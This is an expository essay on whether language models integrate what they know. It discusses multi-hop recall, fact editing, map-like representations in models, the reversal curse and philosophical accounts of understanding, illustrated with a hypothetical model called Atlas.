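When a model recalls an individual fact, it has the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only turn that answer into an output, through an almost perfectly linear operation. Training on individual facts therefore never teaches the upper layers to look anything up. In a two-step question, the model has identified only the intermediate entity by about layer 5, so it must perform the second lookup in those upper layers, which were much less linear on such questions. The linear readout is therefore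 a feature of one-step recall, and a model can have it without being able to use a fact partway through a longer chain.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by building a model that runs its activations through the same layers twice, so the second pass can use any facts stored in the lower layers. This model answered every kind of two-step question, including those on which accuracy had stayed near chance. Writing out the intermediate answer has a similar effect, because it feeds that answer back in at the first layer.

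### Edited facts and their consequences

A person who learns that a friend has become a Japanese citizen will also update their belief about who the friend's head of state is. Cohen and colleagues (2024) called such consequences the "ripple effects" of an edit and built a benchmark for them, which directly tests whether a model's knowledge is integrated.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 213 questions of this type. Fine-tuning taught a model one changed fact at a time, such as a person's new country. The model could then repeat the new fact 97 to 100% of the time, and it usually knew the second fact as well (86 to 91%). It often failed to put them together. "CaKE" in this table is an editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model, and "LEGIBLE" is Shi's own method:

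| Two-step questions answered correctly | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit, using the original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| After LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Even before an edit, the models combined their own facts only about half of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning or CaKE, 25 to 56% of the wrong answers were the new fact itself. For example, a model asked to name a head of state might answer "Japan" because it had learned to produce that word when the person the edit was about came up.

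Shi then looked at the activation at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. In Qwen2.5, at the layer where the model finishes using this activation for the second step, it was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases after fine-tuning, up from 23% before. Although the fine-tuned model output "Japan", the activation it used for the second step was usually still closer to the old country.

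To check that this was the cause, Shi replaced only that activation with the one the unedited model computes for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, accuracy rose from 21–28% across the three models to about 55% in Qwen2.5 and 35–51% in the other two. Substituting the activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model already stored the second fact and could use it once it was given the activation for the right country.

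LEGIBLE trains the phrase to produce this activation from the start. Its success is good evidence of where the failure occurs, but weaker evidence that models integrate new facts by themselves, because the method does the integrating.

Fine-tuning also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. Of the facts the models had known about other people's countries, and similar neighbouring facts, they retained only 26 to 42% after an ordinary edit (46 to 66% with LEGIBLE). The edits thus changed both too little and too much, as also happens in representation shattering, where editing one link distorts a whole ring of entities.

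Models can also be slow to update on information in the prompt. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let recent models explore simulated rooms, then moved some of the objects. The models often kept reporting an object's old position after they had observed the new one. This happened in text-only rooms but was much worse when the models had to rely on images.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

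The studies so far tested separate facts, but a street network involves thousands of facts that have to fit together. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the turns taken in Manhattan taxi rides. The models almost always predicted a legal next turn, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that could not exist, and the models failed when they had to take a detour.

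A model can predict nearly every turn correctly and still be wrong about the map. Suppose two routes end at the same corner, one from the north and one from the east. Someone with a map knows that the same streets lead on from that corner whichever route was taken. A model that has learned which turns usually follow which routes may treat the corner as two different places. It will still continue both familiar routes correctly. The error appears only if a road closure sends the model from one route onto the other, or if a researcher tries to draw a single map that fits everything the model does.

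In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for this merging of routes in small models trained on artificial street networks with 100 junctions. Such a model navigated successfully about 97% of the time. The researchers compared its activations on different routes that had the same destination and the same next junction. If the activations encoded only position and destination, they should have been nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The average was 0.22, compared with 0.03 for unrelated routes. Activations also carry information about the route so far, so they need not match completely, but 0.22 suggests that the model hardly represented these situations as the same.

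Training the models to predict four moves ahead instead of one raised the similarity to 0.32, since a model then has to make the same predictions for two routes with the same future. But it also led models to link places that no street connects. In a minimal example, the training routes were A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, a model trained to look two steps ahead also strengthened the nonexistent link from A to D. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by also training the model to predict the activations it later computes along the real route.

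It is unclear how far the taxi result applies to general language models. The taxi models were trained only on routes, and drivers mostly take sensible ones. Baumgartner and colleagues found that models trained to find shortest paths worked without a map, while one trained on random walks built a usable map. The taxi models may have failed to form a coherent map partly because predicting ordinary rides rarely required one. Even so, the taxi study is a strong reason not to infer a coherent map from good predictions.

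### A city identified from its distances

The most striking success goes in the opposite direction, from scattered facts to what explains them. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could reconstruct dangerous information removed from its training data if indirect hints remained. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or compass direction from one of five unnamed places to a known city. A typical statement put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney.

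No single statement identifies the place. A distance from Sydney leaves a circle of possible locations, a distance from a second city usually narrows this to two points, and a third distance determines which is correct. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not just copy the nearest one. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to exact figures from elsewhere.

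When asked directly which cities the codes stood for (City 50337, for example, was Paris), the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also pick the right country and local food from a list, and they assigned 57% probability to the right food even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They did this without written reasoning or any of the distances in the prompt. The researchers compared these scores with how often a model gave the same answer for the other codes, and the scores were consistently higher.

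Training on thousands of separate statements about distance led to correct answers about food, which none of the statements mentioned, as we would expect if the model had integrated what it learned. This reverses the pattern in Berglund's experiments, where models could use a fact in the prompt but not one from training. When given up to 200 of the distance statements in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities.

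One possible explanation is that the easiest way to predict all the distances is to make the model's activation for "City 50337" resemble its activation for Paris. The model would then also associate City 50337 with everything it already associates with Paris, including its food, without being trained to do so. This would fit Shi's finding that a new fact becomes usable once the model's activation for the phrase matches its activation for the right entity. Nobody has checked this explanation inside these models, and one result doesn't quite fit. The models were much worse at distances to cities within 2,000 km, although a model that treated City 50337 as Paris should have known roughly how far it is from London. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in the fine-tuning data.

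The five cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, all very well known. The ability was weaker on less familiar structures. In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of simple unnamed functions, such as adding 14. The model could often state the function and even compute its inverse. They think the reversal curse did not appear here because the model could already invert arithmetic, whereas nothing it had learned would let it derive the name Daphne Barrington from the title of an invented film. But when it had to apply one learned function after another, it beat the baseline by only 6 points. As in Balesni's experiments, the model had difficulty combining two newly learned items.

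GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models, so the ability may grow with scale. The two models could also differ in ways other than scale, and both are now several generations old.

### Neighbourhoods left out of training

A map is useful because it lets people infer things about places nobody has described. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can make such inferences, using descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, such as "five-minute walk from the beach". They divided each city into a grid, with cells about half a kilometre wide in Los Angeles and a little over a kilometre wide in London, and withheld a random fifth of the cells. They then fine-tuned three recent open models on the rest to describe a location from its position,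 and asked them about the withheld cells.

The baseline copied the descriptions of the four nearest training locations. The scores measure how closely the output matched the real descriptions in meaning (higher is better), with ranges across the three models:

| How the location was given | Los Angeles | London |
|---|---|---|
| No model, copied from the nearest four | 0.521 | 0.531 |
| Label of the grid cell | 0.489–0.493 | 0.508–0.524 |
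| Coordinates written as text | 0.533–0.542 | 0.552–0.560 |
| Coordinates as a continuous code | 0.543–0.552 | 0.561–0.562 |

Models given coordinates did better than copying, so they had learned something about the surrounding area that applied to places they had not seen. The margins are small. For scale, descriptions picked at random scored 0.441 and 0.466 on the training locations. Chu and colleagues also used the generated descriptions to train a separate model that locates places from text. For London, the share of descriptions that this model placed within the most likely 1% of the city rose from 55.1% to at most 56.0% with generated descriptions, and to 55.5% with copied ones.

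Four fifths of the cells were in the training data, so most withheld cells had several neighbours there. The models therefore only had to fill small gaps, which is much easier than describing a district on the far side of an unexplored area. Copying is also a rather weak baseline, because "five-minute walk from the beach" can be false one cell further inland, and a model can do better by writing something typical of the wider area.

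The comparison between the rows is more informative about integration. Models that received only cell labels did worse than copying. Their training data described all the surrounding cells, but the labels did not indicate which cells were next to each other. Coordinates supply this information in the input. The continuous code, which gives nearby places similar inputs, generalized to withheld cells better than text did in nearly every comparison, although text was the best format overall for recalling the training locations.

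The results provide little evidence about what knowledge the models contained before fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, their descriptions of locations in Los Angeles were slightly worse than random ones, and only one of the three models produced descriptions of London locations that were clearly better than random.

### Missing, out of reach or separate

When a model fails to connect two facts, there are three possible explanations. The model may never have stored the link that the question requires. It may have stored the link in a form that it does not retrieve when asked that question. Or it may have stored the facts as separate entries with no shared structure, so that changing or retrieving one has no effect on the other. These explanations call for different experiments, and whether any of them would rule out understanding is a separate question.

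To tell whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but fails to retrieve it, researchers need to help the model retrieve the fact without supplying it. Shi's replacement experiment does this for two-step questions. It gives the model the intermediate country but no information about that country's head of state, so any improvement must come from a fact the model had already stored. Much of the failure on questions about edited facts therefore came from not retrieving stored knowledge. This was also true to some extent of the models' original knowledge, since replacing the activation in the unedited Qwen2.5 raised its accuracy from 51% to 68%.

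Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that the reversal curse reflects a missing link from "B" to "A". If GPT-3 had stored any connection from the film to Daphne Barrington, her name should have become a little more probable than a random one, and it did not. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this more directly in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, using training methods that hide some words of a sentence and make the model fill them in. These methods can teach a model to recover "A" from "B" even though it only sees "A is B". On three benchmarks, they gave reverse accuracies between 17 and 100%. When the researchers never hid the name at the start of the sentence, accuracy fell to 0% on all three. The models therefore needed practice in predicting the name, in addition to seeing the whole sentence.

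It is harder to tell whether frontier models lack the reverse links for real facts or store them but can't retrieve them. Multiple choice and written reasoning can't distinguish these cases, because both let a model work forwards from a candidate answer. A better test would examine the activation for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" before any candidate appears, for instance with the entity lens that Rohweder and colleagues applied to countries and their capitals. If "Tom Cruise" ranked high there but the model still answered incorrectly, that would mean the model stores the link but can't retrieve it.

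The third explanation can hold even when a model answers every question correctly. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that had overcome the reversal curse and found that the activations for a fact and its reverse were still far apart. In a Gemma model, a linear probe could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models had learned two entries instead of one. This is suggestive, but they compared activations just before the model answered, when it was about to produce a film title in one case and a person's name in the other. Those activations would differ even if both answers came from a common record. The linear probe would also have missed a nonlinear connection.

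A more direct test is to edit a fact in one direction and check the other. If both directions depended on a common record, the edit should change both. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which an edit succeeds in the forward direction but doesn't change the reverse answer. It distinguishes whether a model's design allows a reverse answer from whether a particular edit changes it. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, are less tied to one order, but they still show reversal failures.

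Most edits are a poor test of whether a model stores both directions of a fact in one record, because they teach the model to say a new word and may bypass a shared record even if there is one. A fairer experiment would start with facts that a model can recall in both directions without written reasoning. Researchers would then edit one direction with a method like Shi's, which changes how the model represents the entity, and ask the reverse question. If the reverse answer changed to match, the two directions would share some structure. If it stayed the same even though the model's answers about other consequences of the edit had changed, the two directions would very probably be stored separately.

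## What an integrated picture of the world requires

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed different standards for crediting a system with a picture of some part of the world. A model can meet some of these standards and fail others, so it helps to apply them all to one case, a hypothetical language model called Atlas. A linear probe can read the coordinates of thousands of cities from Atlas's activations, including cities in countries left out of the probe's training data. If researchers change Oslo's position in the activations, some of Atlas's answers about Oslo change to match. Atlas correctly answers that Oslo is farther north than Edinburgh and that Oslo and Helsinki lie at about the same latitude.

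But Atlas can't name another capital at Oslo's latitude. After researchers fine-tune it on the news that a company has moved from Rome to Oslo, it repeats the news but still describes the staff's winters as mild. Atlas is invented, and nobody has found all of this in one model, but each part resembles a result from a real model.

### Grasping how things are connected

A person can know many truths about a subject and still not understand it. Philosophers call understanding a whole subject, such as the geography of Europe, *objectual understanding*, and many accounts of it centre on connections. In a review of this literature, Beckmann and Queloz report that Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Others describe it as seeing how the parts of something fit together.

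Kvanvig also holds that the central claims in such a body of information must be true. Catherine Elgin disagrees, arguing that it can include useful falsehoods as long as it fits the facts well enough to support good inferences. For example, scientists understand gases partly through the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space, although no such gas exists. Her standard suits maps, since every flat map of the world distorts shapes or sizes and people still learn geography from one.

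It is harder to say what it takes to *grasp* a connection, but representing it does not seem to be enough. Atlas's activations contain the distances between cities, but so does a printed atlas, which understands nothing. This is a good reason to treat grasping as an ability, as Alison Hills does. On her account, someone who understands why a thing is so can also draw the right conclusion in a new but similar case. Atlas shows some of this ability when it compares two cities, but not when the company moves.

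People can have an ability that they are temporarily unable to use. A geographer with a high fever may fail to answer any question but still understand geography. A fair test therefore measures what someone can do in good conditions, and it is unclear what those conditions are for language models. Suppose Atlas got the company's winters right once it could reason in writing. Its defenders could compare it to a mathematician who needs paper but still understands the mathematics. The comparison seems fair, though it leaves open how the facts were connected before Atlas started writing.

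Positions on a map also connect facts only weakly, because they explain nothing by themselves. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a child who knows from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire but can't explain how. Atlas might similarly know that Oslo's December days are short without understanding why. To understand this, it would have to connect the city's latitude with the tilt of the Earth's axis, and probes for coordinates don't test whether it does.

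A follower of Kvanvig could therefore accept the third premise of the argument for integration, that Atlas's map mirrors relations in the world, but object that these are the wrong relations. The reply is that integrated knowledge requires less than understanding does. A taxi driver who can combine any two facts about a city's streets has integrated knowledge of them, even without knowing why the streets run as they do.

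Understanding also comes in degrees, and Wei notes that the standard depends on the setting. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it understands the orbit well enough for a classroom, but not for a university seminar. Wei formalizes this in a logic with numbered levels, where anyone who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones. Less specific explanations rank lower, so the explanation that lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line started a forest fire ranks below any that names just one of these causes. Similarly, a model that stores only that Oslo is Nordic can explain the city's short days less well than a model that stores Oslo's latitude. On this view, Atlas may understand geography well enough for a quiz but not well enough to advise the company.

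### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz also start from connections, but they divide understanding into three kinds according to what a model's internal mechanisms connect.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

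*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. It can be static, when the connection is fixed in the weights, or dynamic, as when Othello-GPT updates its internal representation of the board after every move.

*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with one procedure that produces them. The main example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and other researchers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 55 and 71, the sum is 126, so the correct answer is 13. At first the model memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%.

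By then the model had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle with 113 steps. To add a and b, it combines their angles, and it scores each possible answer c by

cos(360° × k(a + b − c) / 113),

which is 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be safe. With k = 20, it would score only 0.44, but other wrong answers far from 13 would then score well. The model therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer does well on all of them. It no longer needs the memorized sums.

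Such a procedure is fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish it from finding a new rule on the spot, which the ARC-AGI puzzles test. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.

Atlas has many static facts about Oslo, and it has conceptual understanding of the city if "Oslo" and "the capital of Norway" activate the same feature. It has principled understanding if it answers questions about distance with one procedure that takes any two positions and returns the distance between them, rather than by recalling distances stated in texts. For famous cities, both methods would give the same answers.

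A model might also do both at once. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models usually run several mechanisms in parallel, some good and some shallow. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is about 92, another works out that it ends in 95, and another that its last digit is 5. These mechanisms work together, but mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of syllogisms, but other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible and can override it. A model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one about apples being fruit.

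They also cite work by Jack Merullo and others that tries to separate the two sorts of mechanism across a whole model. The method measures how much a small change to a weight increases the model's error, averaged over many texts. Removing the parts of the model where such changes hardly mattered suppressed word-for-word recitation and answering questions from memory, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text mostly survived. This doesn't show that factual knowledge is stored in isolated pieces, because the method only separates widely used weights from rarely used ones. A fact about Oslo matters in very few texts, so the weights that store it would have a low average even if they were closely connected with everything else the model stores about Norway.

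Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They accept that people rely on shortcuts too, but think people can override them and look for fewer, more general principles. On their view, Atlas could answer correctly without using the map, or fail even though it has one. They can therefore accept the fourth premise, that the model uses its organized knowledge, for some tasks and deny it for others.

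This position could become impossible to refute if its defenders credited every success to a unifying mechanism and blamed every failure on a shortcut. To avoid that, they have to identify the mechanism first, by intervening on the model, and then predict which questions it will enable the model to answer.

### Definitions of a world model

Li and colleagues leave understanding aside and define a world model by its place in a network's computation. Take the world, and a simplified version of it, such as a list of cities with their coordinates. There are two routes from one to the other. A cartographer can measure the cities directly. Or someone can write about the cities, feed the text to the network and apply a simple readout, such as a linear probe, to its activations. The network contains a world model if the two routes lead to the same result:

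readout(activations(text(world))) = simplified world.

For Oslo, both routes should give about 60° north and 11° east. Approximate agreement is enough.

This alone would let in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add further conditions:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple readout works on the network's input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple readout works on the network's output.
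- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, so that changing it has predictable effects.

They name Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as a case where more work is needed to show that the world model is learned, because word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear map. Barenholtz has since done some of that work and found that Llama-2's local geography was mostly absent from word vectors. The finer detail is therefore more likely to have been learned than the coarse layout of the continents, which remains in doubt.

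But what counts as a language model's input is debatable. Atlas receives the word "Oslo", which reveals little about latitude, and is never given a table of the word counts in its training text. Atlas has learned nearly all of its map if the input is the prompt, but it may have learned much less if the input is the whole training text.

The condition on outputs may be too strict if taken literally. Coordinates remain readable in Llama-2's upper layers, and the model's scores for possible next tokens are almost a linear function of its last activation. There are 32,000 scores and at most 8,192 numbers in the activation, so a linear formula can usually recover the activation, and therefore the coordinates, from the scores. Li and colleagues wanted to exclude cases where the task itself requires the property, such as sentiment in a network trained to detect it, and presumably didn't intend to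 exclude a map like this one.

The definition doesn't require good answers. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues use a behavioural standard, asking whether a single map could fit everything a model does. Atlas could meet the definition but fail this standard, because it has an internal map that affects some of its answers, but no single world fits its claims about the company.

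Li and colleagues' conditions cover roughly the first four premises of the argument for integration and leave out the fifth, about combining stored information.

### The same information under different prompts

Atlas can confirm that Helsinki shares Oslo's latitude but can't name Helsinki when asked for a city at that latitude. Egan describes the same pattern in a woman called Lucille. When asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she hesitates and says she doesn't know, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says yes, of course. A strong belief that the name was Gretl would explain only her second answer, and uncertainty would explain only her first.

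Egan also distinguishes ignorance from failing to use what one knows. When a power cut turned off the television, a friend of Egan's went upstairs to check email on the computer, despite knowing that computers need electricity. People typically recognize such mistakes at once, which suggests a test for Atlas. If Atlas corrects its answer about the winters when a researcher reminds it that the company is now in Oslo, it had the information and failed to apply it.

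Robert Stalnaker proposed that a person can be in several belief states at the same time, and believes something if at least one of those states entails it. By this rule, Atlas believes that the company is in Oslo and also that it is in Rome. Elga and Rayo find the rule tempting but reject it. They would ascribe a belief only if the person's access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people normally expect from someone with that belief. A short access table for Atlas would look like this:

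| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Asked to compare Oslo and Helsinki | Both lie at about 60° north |
| Asked to name a capital at Oslo's latitude | None |
| Asked where the company is | Oslo |
| Asked about the staff's winters | The company is in Rome |

By Elga and Rayo's standard, it would be misleading to say either that Atlas believes the company has moved or that it doesn't believe this, and the table is more informative than either statement.

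The rows of an access table must not be too narrow. A table with a separate row for every possible question would list the subject's responses without explaining them. This matters for language models because small changes of wording can change their answers. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it was right every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the example shows a limit to explaining behavior in terms of fragments. Lewis had one stable map of Princeton on the train and another on the street, but if a model's answers change with every synonym, it has no stable fragments, and an access table can't explain what it does.

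Even when the pattern is stable, fragmentation may not explain it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two explanations of limited access. One divides a person's beliefs into separate states, and the other appeals to how the person processes representations. Atlas might have a single map and fail to name Helsinki because that requires searching through every capital, and more computation could fix the search. Or it might store the company's location separately for different questions, and then more computation would not make two conflicting records agree.

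Access tables can't distinguish these explanations, and Elga and Rayo don't intend them to. They borrow a comparison with book buyers, who care only that a book arrives quickly, not whether the shop had it in stock or printed it to order. Researchers who study a model's activations do care about the equivalent difference, because they want to know what is stored inside the model.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) represent one state of mind as a family of probability assignments, each tied to a kind of choice. They assume that as a person's attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical information become available. Written reasoning in a language model may work similarly. Each sentence the model writes changes the prompt for the next one, so it may let the model use information it couldn't use before.

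Knowledge that a model stores in an organized way but can use only with certain prompts is therefore integrated in one respect and fragmented in another. Atlas's positions for thousands of cities fit together, and it can combine some of them, but its knowledge is fragmented for the questions about the company. Someone who takes this view can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth as it stands, because Atlas combines what it stores only in some situations. A defender of the fifth premise can reply that no one's knowledge would count as integrated if the premise had to hold without exception.

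### San Diego and Reno

People's memory of geography shows how high the standard should be. In 1978, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people to judge the direction from one city to another from memory. People judged San Diego to be west of Reno, but San Diego, at about 117° west, is east of Reno, at about 120°. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people remember that California is west of Nevada and infer the positions of the cities from those of the states.

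Elga and Rayo cite several studies as evidence that people's representations of spatial layouts are fragmented, including work by Barbara Tversky, who has compared people's mental maps to collages. A rival explanation for the maps that probes find in language models is that the models store a hierarchy of region labels. If people also locate cities partly by region, such labels alone don't show that a model lacks a real map, unless people lack one too.

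Americans can make the Reno mistake and still have a picture of their country. They can plan a drive across it, notice when someone describes an impossible route, and guess which of two cities is colder. They can also learn from a correction. Someone who looks at a map and sees that California's coast slants southeast can infer that Los Angeles might be east of Reno too, which it is.

Atlas could have a good picture of the world and still forget Helsinki or misjudge a direction. But such a picture is useful partly because one correction can improve many answers, so it is more serious that Atlas learned the news about the company and did not update the answers that depended on it. People don't always manage this either. Egan's friend had just noticed the power cut and still went upstairs to use the computer.

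Researchers could run the Reno test on a language model and compare its answer with the city locations that a probe decodes from its activations. If the probe correctly placed San Diego east of Reno but the model answered "west", the model probably inferred its answer from the positions of California and Nevada and did not use its more precise information about the cities. If the probe made the same mistake as the model, the error would be in the model's internal map.

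### Tacit knowledge

A rule that cities lie in the same direction as their states may explain the Reno mistake, even though nobody who makes the mistake consults a written rule. The philosopher Martin Davies used the term *tacit knowledge* for rules that a system doesn't represent explicitly but that describe the causal structure behind its behaviour. He thought neural networks of the usual kind could not have tacit knowledge, but Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can.

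Budding contrasts tacit knowledge with two other things. A database that contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge. A system that merely behaves as if it followed a rule *conforms* to it, and many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. For tacit knowledge, Davies sets three conditions:

1. The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. When several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal component is responsible for all of them.
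3. The inputs that share this pattern also have a physical property in common, which brings that component into play.

Suppose a network answers "Paris" to a dozen differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. If it has memorized each answer separately, changing one leaves the other eleven the same, but if one component produces them all, changing that component alters all twelve. Intervening on the network can therefore distinguish the two cases, even though the original answers are identical in both.

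Davies thought neural networks fail the third condition, because their activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations only need to be similar enough to set off the same processing. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar vectors, which could be enough.

For the second condition, Budding relies on experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in GPT-J by editing one of its MLPs. The edits usually carried over to other wordings of the same fact and left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding calls this compelling but preliminary evidence. The edits were imperfect, and other researchers found that editing a layer other than the one where the fact seemed to be stored worked about as well. So the successful edits don't establish where the common component is, or whether there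 is only one.

Davies's test requires more or less integration depending on which pattern one chooses. GPT-J does fairly well if the pattern is "questions about where the Eiffel Tower is", but "questions whose answers depend on where it is" is much more demanding. Budding mentions one encouraging case, in which a model edited to place the tower in Berlin wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. But Shi found in experiments that edits often fail to change what a model says about such consequences. Atlas could have tacit knowledge that the company is in Oslo, because it gives that answer however the question is worded, and still be wrong about the winters there.

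Some philosophers hesitate to call tacit states beliefs for much the same reason. According to Budding, they argue that people can use beliefs in a wide range of contexts, while tacit knowledge mostly serves specific ones. Budding leaves this dispute aside, but it is closely related to the question of integration. The case for tacit knowledge supports the fourth premise, that a model uses its stored structure, but does not settle the fifth.

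### Maps that don't know the way home

Yildirim and Paul credit language models with *instrumental knowledge*, which they define by the ability to do well on many tasks. People also have *worldly knowledge*, which draws on a world model, meaning a simplified causal picture whose structure matches that of real objects, places and people. This is a stronger sense of "world model" than Li and colleagues use. Someone with such a picture of balls and boxes would give the same answer if a question said "sphere" and "cube" instead.

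They think a model might acquire some worldly knowledge because the best way to compress text may be to recover the processes that produced it. They admit that this takes "a leap of faith". Othello-GPT shows that it can happen in a tiny, fully known world. In most realistic settings, they expect models to acquire only partial worldly knowledge. That may be enough, because a detailed simulation takes a lot of computation and many tasks don't need one. So they can accept the third premise for a board game while doubting how far it holds for ordinary subjects.

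Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that this still credits models with far too much. "The map does not know the way home," they write. In their view, language models are likewise tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They can accept that Atlas contains an accurate map, but they reject the fourth premise, that Atlas uses it, and the word "knowledge" in the conclusion.

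One reply is that they compare the whole of Atlas to a map, when only part of it resembles one. A paper map needs a separate reader, but Atlas's later layers respond to the map that its earlier layers produce, and changing that map changes the answers. Goddu and colleagues could answer that a satellite navigation device also contains both a map and a program that reads it, yet doesn't know the way home because it has no goals of its own. If knowledge requires such goals, as they seem to think, then probing or changing a model's map could not show that the model knows anything.

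Whether a system's information is integrated doesn't depend on whether the system knows anything. One navigation device might plan every route from a single map, while another keeps a separate map for each destination. When a road closes, one correction fixes every route on the first device, but the second will still send drivers down that road on some routes until its other maps are corrected too.

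They also argue that prediction can't lead to causal understanding. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light appear on a wall in a regular order can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside causes the pattern, or what would change it. In their view, people develop the idea of a cause by acting on the world. This argument is weaker against language models than it first appears, because much of their training text reports what happened when people intervened, such as by cutting off a flame's oxygen. Developers also train models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, where a model's own output determines whether it succeeds. This doesn't show that models have the concept of a cause, but it does show that they learn from the results of actions as well as from regular sequences of events.

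### Giving and asking for reasons

Another objection would apply even if Atlas answered every question perfectly. It comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom's *inferentialism*, which explains meaning through the practice of giving and asking for reasons. A person who says that Oslo is far north commits to that claim. Others can challenge the claim, and they stop treating the speaker as entitled to it if the speaker can't defend it.

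In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that language models do not take part in this practice, although the sentences they produce enter it. People decide whether an output is correct, and only people are accountable for what follows from it. Taking part depends on one's position among others, so Fenoglio holds that no behaviour could prove that a model takes part and that greater capability would not make it a participant. Similarly, nobody could tell from a chess piece's wood that it is a bishop, because that depends on the game people play with it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

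In the case of Atlas, this is an objection to the third premise. The activations may be arranged like the cities of Europe, but on this view they are not *about* those cities until people interpret them.

Animals make strict inferentialism hard to accept as an account of all knowledge. A rat doesn't give reasons for what it does, yet the map in its hippocampus seems to help it find its way. A strict inferentialist can deny that the rat knows anything in the full sense, but still needs a word for what the rat has. One could then ask whether the rat uses the same map to find food and to escape. Similarly, whether correcting Oslo's position changes Atlas's other answers about the city is a causal question, and the result doesn't depend on who is accountable for those answers.

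A milder form of inferentialism drops the requirement of social standing. It holds that understanding a concept mainly consists in mastering its connections to other concepts, and Beckmann and Queloz note that some philosophers find this approach especially well suited to language models. On this version, whether Atlas means anything by "Oslo", and what it means, depends on the conclusions it draws when the word appears. If it can infer that Oslo is north of Edinburgh but not that a company based there faces cold winters, its concept of Oslo is thinner than most people's. Each new inference it masters would add to what it means by the word.
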